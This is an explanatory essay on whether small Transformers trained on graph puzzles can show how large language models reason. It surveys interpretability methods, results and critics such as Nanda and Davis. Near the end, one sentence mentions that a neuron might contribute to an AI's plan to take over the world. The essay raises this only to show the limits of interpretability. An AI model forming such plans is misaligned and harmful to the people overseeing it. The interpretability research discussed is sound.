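# Are graph tasks still a useful testbed for understanding Transformers in the era of large language models?

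## The question, and the background it needs

Graph tasks are small puzzles about networks of points and connections, such as finding a route from one point to another. Transformers are the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other large language models. Researchers train Transformers on graph tasks to find out how they arrive at an answer, which is easier to study when every step can be checked. Researchers don't need the answers themselves, since textbook algorithms find them almost instantly.

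In an October 2025 blog post about graphs and large language models (LLMs), *Graph for LLM (1)*, Xinnan Dai of Michigan State University asked, "Do We Still Need Graph Research in the LLM Era?" Dai answers yes, arguing that graphs are "clean, interpretable, and minimal" and therefore good for testing hypotheses about Transformers. The post's examples are reasoning in hidden vectors, reinforcement learning, and reasoning steps viewed as graphs. Dai has a stake in the answer, since the post also announces two of Dai's own papers on small Transformers and graph tasks.

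The question arises because a model trained on graph puzzles may not compute in the same way as a large language model. A language model has billions of weights and has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while a model trained on graph puzzles may have five layers and a vocabulary of a few dozen symbols.

### What a Transformer does

A Transformer works on tokens, the words, pieces of words or single symbols into which software splits a text. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that lets non-experts look inside language models. In graph tasks, researchers usually give each node its own token, which avoids the complication of a name split across several tokens.

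The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. Every position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from its current vector $x_i$, and the match between one position's query and another's key decides how much information passes:

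$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one for each position $i$, so a large weight on one position leaves little for the others. A layer can run several of these attention "heads" in parallel. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately and also adds its result to that vector. Every layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

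After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the layers, known as a forward pass, yields one token. For a longer answer, the software appends that token to the input and runs the model again. In training by next-token prediction, the model assigns some probability $p$ to the actual next token, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce $-\log p$. This loss contains no term for routes or plans, so any ability to plan that results from this training is a by-product of predicting tokens.

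Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each token they write gives them another forward pass of computation. How much a model can compute in a single pass still matters, however. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that a model following a path one step at a time may, in the worst case, have to search ahead within a single pass to avoid a wrong turn.

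### Graphs and graph tasks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example with four edges: 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 and 2→4. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a loop, and node 2 also leads to node 4, which has no outgoing edges.

This graph illustrates the usual tasks. In edge existence, the model determines whether the graph contains a particular edge, such as 2→4, which is present, or 4→2, which isn't. In reachability, it determines whether any path leads from one node to another. Node 3 can reach node 4 through 1 and 2, but node 4 can't reach any other node. In the shortest-path task, the model finds the route with the fewest edges, which from 1 to 4 is 1, 2, 4. In pattern-finding, it lists the nodes that make up a given shape, here the triangle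 1, 2, 3. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sequence to Structure*, trained small Transformers to do this for shapes of three to five nodes.

These tasks differ a lot in difficulty. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by how well parallel computation handles them. Edge existence and counting nodes are "retrieval" tasks, which take one look-up or one sum over the input. Connectivity, meaning whether a path joins two nodes when edges run both ways, is "parallelizable" because a model can work out many partial connections at once and merge them. Parallel work helps less with the harder "search" tasks, which include shortest path and finding whether a path exists when edges have a direction.

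A Transformer takes in sequences, so researchers have to write the graph as one. Dai, Lo and colleagues list the edges, then the query, then the answer:

`1 2 | 2 3 | 3 1 | 2 4   S 1 E 4   1 2 4`

The bars separate the edges, S marks the start and E the end. At test time the model receives everything through `E 4` and has to produce `1 2 4`, one token per forward pass. The 1 is trivial because it copies the start node, and the 2 is nearly as easy because only one edge leaves node 1. At node 2 the model has to choose, since edges lead to both 3 and 4 and the right one depends on the end node.

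Other groups write the same information differently. An adjacency list gives each node followed by its neighbours, as in `1 : 2 , 2 : 3 4 , 3 : 1`. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses three tokens per edge (source, target and a marker) and puts the goal before the starting node. Saparov and colleagues ask only for the next node on the path, and in one experiment they replaced the edges with sentences of the form "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", so that finding a path amounts to finding a proof. Their small models behaved much the same on the sentences as on the symbols, and in both versions training got harder as the graphs grew. This is some evidence that the difficulty doesn't come from the notation. It is only weak evidence about natural text, though, since every sentence came from the same template.

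### A graph in the prompt, or a graph in the weights

The token sequence above contains the whole graph. When researchers train a model this way, they typically generate a new graph for every example and shuffle the node names, so memorizing particular edges doesn't help and the model has to learn a general procedure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the in-context set-up.

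In what they call the in-weights set-up, there is one fixed graph and the prompt never contains it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, train a model on sample paths, each written as the start, the goal and then the path itself. For the four-node graph, the training text might contain these lines:

`1 4 1 2 4`
`3 2 3 1 2`
`2 1 2 3 1`

A test prompt is then just `3 4`, and the model should continue with `3 1 2 4`. The prompt contains no edge list, so the model must have stored the edges in its weights during training.

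Two tables hold enough information to do this. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in entry $(i,k)$ if an edge runs from $i$ to $k$. The reachability matrix $R$ has a 1 in entry $(t,k)$ if node $k$ can reach the goal $t$. From node $i$, a valid next step is any node $k$ with

$$A_{(i,k)} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{(t,k)} = 1.$$

Suppose the path has got to node 2 and the goal is node 1. The adjacency matrix allows 3 and 4, and the reachability matrix rules out 4, the dead end. (In a graph with a loop, this rule can go round the loop a few times before it arrives. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same set-up on graphs without loops, where this can't happen.)

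Wang and colleagues prove that a Transformer with one layer and one attention head can store both tables and follow the rule with an arbitrarily small probability of error. This is a result about expressivity, meaning that some setting of the weights solves the task. It doesn't establish learnability, which is whether training finds such a setting.

Results on graph tasks can depend heavily on whether the graph is given in the prompt or stored in the model's weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues worked with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave one central node, and the model must give the path from the centre to the tip of a named branch. With the graph in the prompt, models trained on next-token prediction fail even on tiny stars. To store a graph in the weights, the researchers trained models on all the edges of one fixed star and on three quarters of its paths, then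 tested them on branches whose full paths had never appeared in training. On stars of up to 50,000 nodes, these models picked the correct first step with accuracy as high as 100 per cent. Depending on which of these experiments they read, someone could conclude that Transformers can't plan or that they plan very well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against carrying lessons from one set-up to the other and complain that the literature rarely makes the distinction explicit.

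Language models are given both kinds of problem. A route puzzle pasted into a chat window resembles the in-context set-up. A question about the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace resembles the in-weights set-up, because the model has to chain two facts it learned in training.

One set-up can also turn into another by accident. If all the graphs in the prompts are pieces of one larger graph, a model may memorise the larger graph. Dai, Lo and colleagues observed this with a ten-node graph. Their model learned to find paths through the full graph before it learned to use only the edges in the prompt.

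### Other uses of graphs

The dispute here is about graph tasks as a testbed, and most graph research falls outside it. A testbed is a task and model that researchers choose because they can control everything about them. That control lets researchers test claims about mechanism, the steps by which weights and activations turn an input into an output. Saparov and colleagues use "testbed" in this sense. A program generates their graphs, so they have practically unlimited training data and can remove shortcuts, which are rules that happen to give right answers without any search.

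The same puzzles are also used to benchmark ability. *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) reports that Transformers of about 60 million parameters, trained for the tasks, outperformed Google's PaLM 2, which was prompted in several ways with graphs described in words. Such scores soon go out of date (PaLM 2 is now several generations old), and they measure how often a model is right but don't show how it reached its answers.

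Graphs can also supply a language model with outside knowledge. *Graph-Assisted Large Language Models*, a survey of this work, covers systems that use graphs to correct or extend what a model writes, organise its intermediate steps, or coordinate several models. Someone could consider toy path-finding tasks a waste of time and still want to connect a language model to a good database of facts.

Graphs are also used to depict a model's own computation, and this is the use most easily confused with the testbed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw attribution graphs. The nodes are mostly active features, patterns inside the model that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and the edges measure how strongly one feature contributes to another. The prompt needn't involve graphs; in one of their examples, a model completes an acronym. Some work combines the two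 uses. *GraphGhost* (2025) trains a five-layer Transformer on path-finding as a toy example and also builds graphs out of a model's computation. But the graph in the prompt and the graph of the computation are different objects, and Dai reports in *Graph for LLM (1)* that he tried to match them directly and failed.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from a handful of tools. Two queries on the four-node graph help show what each tool does. The query `S 1 E 4` has the answer `1 2 4`, and `S 1 E 3` has the answer `1 2 3`, so changing one token in the query changes only the last step of the answer.

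An attention map is a plot of the weights $a_{ij}$. It might show that the model attends strongly to the tokens of the edge `2 4` at the last step. Attention maps are easy to produce and intuitive, but they can mislead. Saparov and colleagues found layers in which a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that one token.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict a property, such as whether node 4 is reachable from the current node. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, rates the causal evidence from probes as weak.

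The logit lens takes the conversion step that normally follows the last layer and applies it to an earlier one. On the query `S 1 E 4`, it could show the layer at which 4 replaces 3 as the most likely next token. The method needs no extra training, but it assumes that earlier layers encode information the same way as the last, which is only roughly true.

Interventions on activations come closer to an ordinary experiment. In ablation, researchers set part of the computation to zero or to an average value and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they run the model on `S 1 E 4`, save one internal vector, and insert it at the same place during a run on `S 1 E 3`. If the model now answers 4, that vector carried the information about the goal. The same procedure works on language models. Lincroft and colleagues change a model's completion of a sentence about the Colosseum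 from Rome to Paris by inserting one vector from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and colleagues count such interventions among the strongest evidence available, but caution that they can introduce artefacts and that each one requires a separate forward pass. Small models have an obvious advantage here, because with five layers and a prompt of under twenty tokens, testing every layer at every position takes fewer than a hundred runs.

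Circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, tries to recover a whole chain of steps at once. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, built from features that are easier to interpret than single neurons, and then trace which features feed into which on a given prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that does this for popular open-weight language models. The method gives only a partial picture. On an 18-layer language model, the best substitute matched the original's most likely next token only half the time. A correction for each prompt makes the outputs match exactly but doesn't guarantee that the steps match. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can trace what information moved between two positions but not explain why it moved. This limitation matters for path-finding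 because much of the task is looking up the right edge.

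## The case for graphs: clean, interpretable and minimal

In *Graph for LLM (1)*, Dai calls graphs clean, interpretable and minimal without explaining the words. Their practical meaning is clearer from papers on Transformers trained on graph tasks.

### Clean

In a graph task, the researcher knows the right answer and the right intermediate steps, because at any node a textbook algorithm can list which next nodes still lead to the goal. When a model makes a mistake, the researcher can tell at which step it happened, and whether the model used an edge that doesn't exist or followed a real one to a dead end.

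*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) reports, as Dai, Lo and colleagues also found, that early in training a Transformer uses edges that are in the full graph but missing from the prompt. The paper calls this path reuse and offers it as an explanation of some hallucinations. These errors would have looked random without a complete list of the graph's edges.

Natural text rarely comes with such a list. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) needed to know which steps in a language model's solutions were wrong. For arithmetic expressions, a simple program could check every step. For GSM8K, a popular dataset of school maths word problems, they had a larger language model judge the steps and then reviewed many of its labels by hand.

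Graph tasks are also clean in the sense that researchers can change one feature of a problem and hold the rest constant. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) uses matched pairs of graphs to test whether models take shortcuts. One set of pairs varies the number of edges leading into the possible answers. This strongly affected the accuracy of models that answered immediately or after blank filler tokens, so these models were partly guessing from a local cue. It barely affected models that wrote out a chain of thought. *Let Me Think!* (2025), which calls graph connectivity "a basic testbed for reasoning", removes such cues by design. Each of its graphs consists of two identical, separate pieces with one candidate answer in each, and the model has to say which candidate is in the same piece as the start node. Because the pieces are identical, counting edges around the candidates does not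 help identify the right one.

### Interpretable

A graph's nodes and edges are clearly defined, so researchers can look for them inside a model. In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on paths through a fixed 100-node graph that was not in the prompt. From the trained weights, they computed how strongly each current node pushes the model towards each possible next node, and compared the resulting table with the graph's adjacency matrix. In the part they display, the large entries corresponded exactly to the graph's edges.

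They did the same for reachability and found that the weights held the pairs of nodes that the training paths had shown to be connected, but pairs connected only by joining pieces of different training paths had weights about as low as unconnected pairs. The model was also much less accurate on queries that needed several such joins. The weights therefore explain a failure, which is what researchers hope to get from looking inside a model. Nobody could make the same comparison for a language model's knowledge of geography, for example, because there is no complete table of what the model should have stored.

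### Minimal

A language model asked whether one can get from Paris to Lyon by train may know the answer without reading the timetable in the prompt. Graph tasks avoid this problem by leaving out everything except the structure. In one experiment in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), the nodes are named with random single letters, so the model can't rely on what it knows about language. The answer to half the questions is yes, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right only half the time.

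Graph tasks also make leaked test data less of a worry, because a program can generate new graphs after a model has been trained. Questions from public maths tests, by contrast, may well be in a language model's training data, along with their solutions.

### Difficulty, baselines and proofs

Supporters of graph tasks also point out that researchers can set the difficulty and generate as many problems as they need. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) varies the "lookahead" from 2 to 800. Lookahead is roughly how many steps a model must search before it can tell which edge leads to the goal. The paper comes with its generator, so anyone can make more graphs of any depth.

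Graphs allow exact control of difficulty only when they are designed for it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) explains that in a random graph with many edges, almost all nodes are close together, and in one with few edges, most pairs of nodes have no path between them. Adding nodes therefore doesn't reliably make the problem require more steps. On random graphs of 24 nodes and 24 edges, a model reached about 80 per cent accuracy mostly by answering that the two nodes were connected, and it recognised only 60 per cent of the unconnected pairs. The paper recommends graphs made of cycles, in which two nodes can be n steps apart in a graph of 2n nodes.

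Sanford and colleagues call graph tasks a "compelling testbed" and add that they come with a good baseline. Graph neural networks take a graph as input directly, so researchers can see what a Transformer gains or loses by processing it as a sequence. On connectivity, after 100,000 training examples, a Transformer with 60 million parameters scored 98.0 per cent and the best graph neural network 94.4. With 1,000 examples, the graph neural network scored slightly higher. The tasks are also simple enough to prove theorems about, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* contains proofs about architecture, depth and training in a single framework.

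### Reasoning as a path through a graph

These advantages would matter little if graph tasks had nothing to do with the reasoning people want to understand. Proponents usually argue that the tasks are relevant because a lot of reasoning is implicitly path-finding.

The standard example is Blocksworld, a planning test in which coloured blocks stand on a table or on one another and the model has to turn one arrangement into another. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) represents every arrangement as a node and every legal move as an edge, so that a plan is a path. In the paper's example, the grey, black, red and white blocks all start on the table, and the goal is a single stack with white at the bottom, then black, grey and red. The shortest path has three edges: black onto white, grey onto black, red onto grey. Four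 blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, so the complete graph of the task has only 73 nodes.

The earlier *ALPINE* also describes a program that calls other software as following a path through the possible calls, and a proof as a path from axioms to a theorem. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) make the most general claim in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*. They argue that the tasks that benefit most from writing out steps can all be represented as paths through a graph, where the nodes are intermediate results and the edges are basic skills, such as adding two numbers. They assume that the model performs every skill perfectly, so any failure in their experiments is a failure to choose the right next step. Their reason is that getting a single step wrong is the most trivial way to fail, while failures of planning are less well understood.

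Graph tasks can also be adapted as language models change. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) represents the written reasoning of earlier language models as a direct path from start to goal. For newer models, which try several strategies, backtrack and start again, it uses a random walk on a similar graph.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case looks like this:

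1. Researchers want to know how Transformers carry out reasoning that takes several steps.
2. To test a claim about this, they need a task with known steps, control over the data, and a model small enough to take apart.
3. Graph tasks meet these needs better than natural text does.
4. Much multi-step reasoning can be written as a path through a graph.
5. Writing it this way keeps what matters about the reasoning, so a mechanism that solves the graph version is a good guess at what a language model does with the original problem.

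If all five hold, graph tasks are a good place to find and test hypotheses about how language models reason.

The claim that the abstraction keeps what matters carries most of the weight. The claims about control are hard to dispute. That reasoning can be written as a path is true almost by definition, since any process that moves from one state to another traces a path through its states. (Even so, the fit isn't perfect. Wang and colleagues note in *ALPINE* that a step in a proof often needs several earlier results at once, which an ordinary edge can't express.)

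Turning Blocksworld into a graph hides the structure that its arrangements share. In *Benefits and Pitfalls*, Wang and colleagues say they remove the language "while retaining the same problem difficulty". The plan does take the same number of moves either way, but a model that reads about the blocks in words can apply a general rule to arrangements it has never seen, namely that a block may move only if nothing is on top of it. In the graph version, each arrangement is a single arbitrary token. The tokens don't show that two arrangements have the black block in the same place, so the model has to learn the moves for each arrangement separately. With ten blocks, the graph has almost 59 million nodes, although the rule is unchanged.

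*ALPINE* also reports that its findings hold on Blocksworld, but the experiment trains a one-layer Transformer on the graph of block arrangements, without any verbal description of the blocks. It shows that the findings extend to a graph with Blocksworld's structure, and leaves open whether a language model that reads about blocks does anything similar. Wang and colleagues leave whether and how Transformers turn such tasks into path-finding to future work.

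Khona and colleagues' two-layer Transformer reproduced several behaviours known from large language models. For example, it judged more accurately whether two nodes were connected when it wrote out the path first, and the advantage grew when the training paths were shorter than those needed at test time. They explain that the model then has to join short paths together, which is easier one step at a time. These similarities give graph tasks some credibility as an abstraction, though two models can behave alike and still compute differently.

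### Reasoning steps drawn as graphs

Dai gives three examples of ideas that graphs have helped researchers explore. The first is superposition in continuous thoughts, the proposal that a model reasoning in hidden vectors can follow several paths at once. The second is how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, changes its ability to plan. The third is viewing the steps of a model's reasoning as a graph, for which Dai cites *Topology of Reasoning*. Two related works, Dai's own *GraphGhost* and the paper by Zhao and colleagues, appear elsewhere in the post.

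In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought, with their base models. The main pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its base, Qwen2.5-32B. They turned each model's solution to a maths problem into a graph. For each line of the solution, which they treated as one step, they averaged the model's internal vectors at a layer about nine tenths of the way up. They then sorted the lines from all the problems into 200 clusters of similar vectors, which are the graph's nodes. One cluster contained multiplications, another additions, and another lines beginning with "Wait", in which the model reconsiders. For each problem, an edge runs from the cluster of each line to the cluster of the next.

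They measured three properties of these graphs. A cycle occurs when the solution returns to a cluster it had left. The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two nodes, with each edge counted by the distance between its clusters. The small-world index is

$$S = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $C$ measures how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, $L$ is the average path length, and the "rand" values are those expected of a random graph of the same size and density. A high index means tight local groups without correspondingly long routes between them.

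The reasoning model scored higher on all three measures. It had about five cycles per problem and a small-world index about six times that of the base model. Cycles were more common on harder problems, and the difference between the models remained when the researchers used 50 or 100 clusters. Diameters also grew with model size. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on two versions of a dataset of 1,000 worked solutions. The version that produced larger diameters also led to a higher score on the AIME 2024 maths competition, 56.7 against 50.0 per cent, a difference of two problems out of thirty.

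More cycles didn't always mean better reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle in every AIME solution, a higher rate than the 32-billion-parameter model, but solved fewer problems. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model switching between languages and repeating itself. The graph alone therefore doesn't show whether a cycle is a useful second look or pointless repetition.

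A more basic worry is that reasoning models write longer solutions, which have more chances to return to an old cluster. With 200 clusters, any solution that changes cluster 200 times must have returned to one. Minegishi and colleagues compare the graphs without adjusting for length. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show that such an adjustment can reverse a result. They measured how directly a model's internal vectors travel from the start of a solution to the end. Harder problems went with less direct routes before they corrected for length, but with more direct ones afterwards, in programming, maths and logic alike. Reasoning models still differed from ordinary ones after the correction, but mainly in programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04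 for the others. In maths the figures were 0.05 and −0.11. Directness isn't the same measure as cycles or diameter, so this doesn't refute *Topology of Reasoning*. But until someone repeats that paper's analysis with a correction for length, its numbers may mostly reflect that reasoning models write more.

*GraphGhost* examines tokens rather than lines. Its toy path-finding model found three-step paths in ten-node graphs with 98 per cent accuracy. Circuit tracing suggested that the model merges the two ends of an edge into one representation in its middle layers, then uses this to choose the next node. Dai and colleagues also studied five language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They traced which tokens contributed to a model's final answer, then which tokens contributed to those, and so on back to the question. They merged the results from many questions into one large graph per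 model, in which each node is a particular token at a particular layer.

To find the important nodes, they used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. They muted nodes by setting the corresponding activations to zero. Muting one of the ten top-ranked nodes changed the meaning of the output 58 per cent of the time on average in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 28 per cent of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. For the next ten nodes, the figures were 38 and 25 per cent. In one case, muting "the" at layer 20 made a Qwen model finish its English answer in Chinese. In another, muting the full stop at layer 25 led the model to correct a mistake in a sum about crayons.

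These are real interventions, so the graph does pick out nodes that affect the output, but it's less clear that those nodes have much to do with reasoning. The most influential node in each model was a space at or near the last layer, and erasing such a common token just before the output would probably disrupt almost any text. A better comparison would mute equally common tokens that PageRank had ranked low. The link to the small Transformer is also loose. ProntoQA, one of the datasets, consists of chains of deductions, so it would have been a natural place to check whether language models merge the two ends of a deduction as the small model merges the two ends of an edge. *GraphGhost* instead reports that full stops matter more than commas in this dataset.

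Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, asked whether the graph of a model's computation can reveal a mistake. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and drew an attribution graph for each step of its chain of thought. From each graph they took summary statistics of three kinds: overall figures such as the number of active features, the strength of individual features, and the graph's shape, such as how densely connected it is. They then trained a classifier on these statistics to separate right steps from wrong ones. (Dai's post describes this as running graph neural networks inside language models, but the main classifier is a set of decision trees.)

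They scored the classifier by how often it ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one, where 50 per cent is chance:

| Task | Attribution graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| True/false logic expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| GSM8K word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The classifier's lead is large on the artificial tasks and smaller on word problems. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it would also have to flag about 80 per cent of the right ones. It also didn't carry over well between tasks. When trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it scored 57.0, below the best existing method. The shape of the graph contributed least. Removing the statistics about shape lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those about individual features lowered it to 88.3.

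The most persuasive result comes from a single problem, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The researchers used the graph to identify a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. The model had originally chosen the wrong step but multiplied correctly, so the error was a failure of planning in Khona and colleagues' terms.

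*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reports that simple probes on a model's internal vectors can recover which steps depend on which, and that strengthening this structure can improve the model's later answers.

### A useful description is not yet a good testbed

All of these works use graphs to describe what language models do, and they make a reasonable case that such descriptions are useful. Whether training Transformers on graph puzzles teaches us how language models work, the subject of Dai's claim, is a separate question. Zhao and colleagues, for example, could have found the multiplication feature even if nobody had ever trained a Transformer to find a path.

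Almost anything that changes over time can be drawn as a graph. Sorting ten years of weather records into 200 types of day and linking each day's type to the next day's would produce a graph with cycles and a diameter, but this wouldn't make path-finding puzzles a good way to study the weather. The graph also depends on choices such as where one step ends and the next begins. *Topology of Reasoning* separates steps at line breaks, and Dai concedes that dividing reasoning into steps "isn't always precise".

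Graphs of a model's computation could still support the case for graph tasks if they showed that a small Transformer uses the same mechanism as a language model working on the same problem in words. Dai has come closest so far by trying to match the graph in the prompt to the graph inside the model, but the attempt failed. The evidence for graph tasks as a testbed therefore has to come from Dai's other two examples, superposition and reinforcement learning, where researchers did start from path-finding problems.

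## The case against: language models are now the better object of study

The case for graph tasks depends on mechanisms in small Transformers being a good guide to what language models do. Critics doubt that they are, and some think researchers no longer need such indirect evidence because they can study language models directly.

Most of these critics object to toy models in general (small networks that researchers build because they are easy to study), not to graph tasks in particular. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in a 2023 interview with The Inside View (*Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*), complained about people who write detailed research proposals involving toy models but never plan to check whether real language models behave the same way. He called this "a really crucial mistake" and described real models as "messy and ugly and cursed".

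Nanda objected to leaving out the check, not to using toy models, and some of Nanda's own best-known work analyzed a one-layer Transformer. Others go further and suggest that researchers should start with language models.

### Natural text teaches things that no puzzle contains

A model trained on graph puzzles learns only what helps with graph puzzles. Predicting human writing takes a much wider range of abilities, and a language model may develop mechanisms for them that would be useless on a graph. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything* (2026), gives the example of a neuron that tracks the righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. Cammarata says neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common kinds Goodfire has found.

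Critics can also point to earlier methods that worked on artificially simple models but failed on real language models, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. In a model with 512 neurons, researchers had found a combination of neurons that seemed to represent God. When people looked more closely at such features, they found that one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to religion. This is mainly evidence that the methods didn't carry over, since a mechanism could still be the same in both kinds of model but harder to find in the larger one.

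The best counterexample is induction heads, which Nanda describes in the interview with The Inside View. They let a model continue a pattern it has already seen. Suppose a text contains the name "Neel Nanda" and later the word "Neel" again. One attention head copies information forward by one position, so the vector at "Nanda" records that the previous token was "Neel". At the second "Neel", another head attends to the position with that record, which is "Nanda", and predicts "Nanda" as the next token. The mechanism works even on random tokens, as long as they repeat.

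Nanda and others discovered induction heads in a Transformer with two layers and no feed-forward parts. They then found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later saw them in DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. So a very small model can reveal something true of much larger ones. The two-layer model had learned from ordinary text, however, so the example supports small models more than it supports artificial tasks. (An induction head could also help with a graph puzzle. At node 2 in the edge list `1 2 | 2 3 | 3 1 | 2 4`, it could find that 3 and 4 have followed 2, but it couldn't tell which of them leads to the goal.)

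### The dispute over synthetic word problems

*Physics of Language Models*, a research programme by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and collaborators, studies models on synthetic data for reasons similar to the case for graph tasks, including the worry about leaked test data. Some popular collections of maths problems also contain wording that reveals the right operation, and the leading models are too large to train from scratch in controlled experiments. The programme therefore studies AI systems in an idealised setting that researchers fully control, and compares this approach with the work of Newton and Kepler.

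In Part 2.1 of the series (2024), Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu trained a modified GPT-2 from scratch on artificial school maths problems. Each problem encodes a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose edges link each quantity to those needed to calculate it. A program turns each node into a sentence such as "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13." To answer the question at the end, the model has to work out which quantities matter and calculate them in a workable order. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers wrap round after 22, and 17 + 13 makes 7.

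The model solved 99 per cent of new problems like those in its training data. It also handled problems with 21 operations after training on problems with 15. It nearly always wrote the shortest solution, leaving out quantities it didn't need. Probes suggested that it had identified the necessary quantities before writing the first step.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024) that the experiment has almost nothing to do with how language models solve math word problems. He points out that its sentences are meaningless and all follow one template. The paper he criticizes called its dataset highly diverse because the problems with 15 operations have at least seven billion solution templates, but that is only four or five options per operation. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 23,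 so if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total. Real word problems depend on common sense. To solve one in GSM8K, a reader has to understand that when Mrs Lim sells milk, she has less milk and more money.

Davis also denies that the trained system is a language model of any kind. In his view, a model's training data matters at least as much as its architecture. He thinks the simple models of the 1990s, which predicted words from counts of short word sequences, were almost as close to the original GPT-2 as this Transformer is.

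Davis accepts one result, that the model learned to write the shortest solutions, and finds it rather interesting. He allows that a language model might be able to do whatever this system can. He dismisses the probe evidence, though, as a mere consequence of that result, arguing that a model couldn't reliably write the shortest solution without first computing all of it. But at each step a model could look for one quantity it still needs, without having a complete list at the start, so the probes add information about how the model plans.

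Davis expects the reply that realism was never the aim, and asks why, in that case, the paper uses word problems at all. He says he wouldn't have written his critique if the paper had been presented as a study of Transformers and arithmetic constraints modulo 23. This complaint mostly doesn't apply to graph tasks, since inputs like `1 2 | 2 3` don't resemble English. But the objection that a Transformer without broad training on text isn't a language model still applies, and only comparisons between the two kinds of training can settle how much that matters.

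### One task or thousands

A small model trained to find paths can use all its weights for that. If the graph has ten nodes and the model's vectors have a hundred numbers each, the model can easily represent each node separately. A language model uses the same layers for grammar, facts, tone and arithmetic, often while processing a single word. A component that does one job in the small model may do several in the large one, or many components may share the job.

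Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nanda doubts researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even when the neuron seems easy to understand. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to something different, even a plan to take over the world, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A model that only finds paths gives researchers little practice with this problem.

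The usual explanation for such overlap is feature superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. (Dai's post uses "superposition" differently, to mean that one vector holds several positions in a search.) Much of the theory came from toy models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that the best validation of their toy models was whether the predictions matched what researchers saw in real networks. One prediction is that if a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

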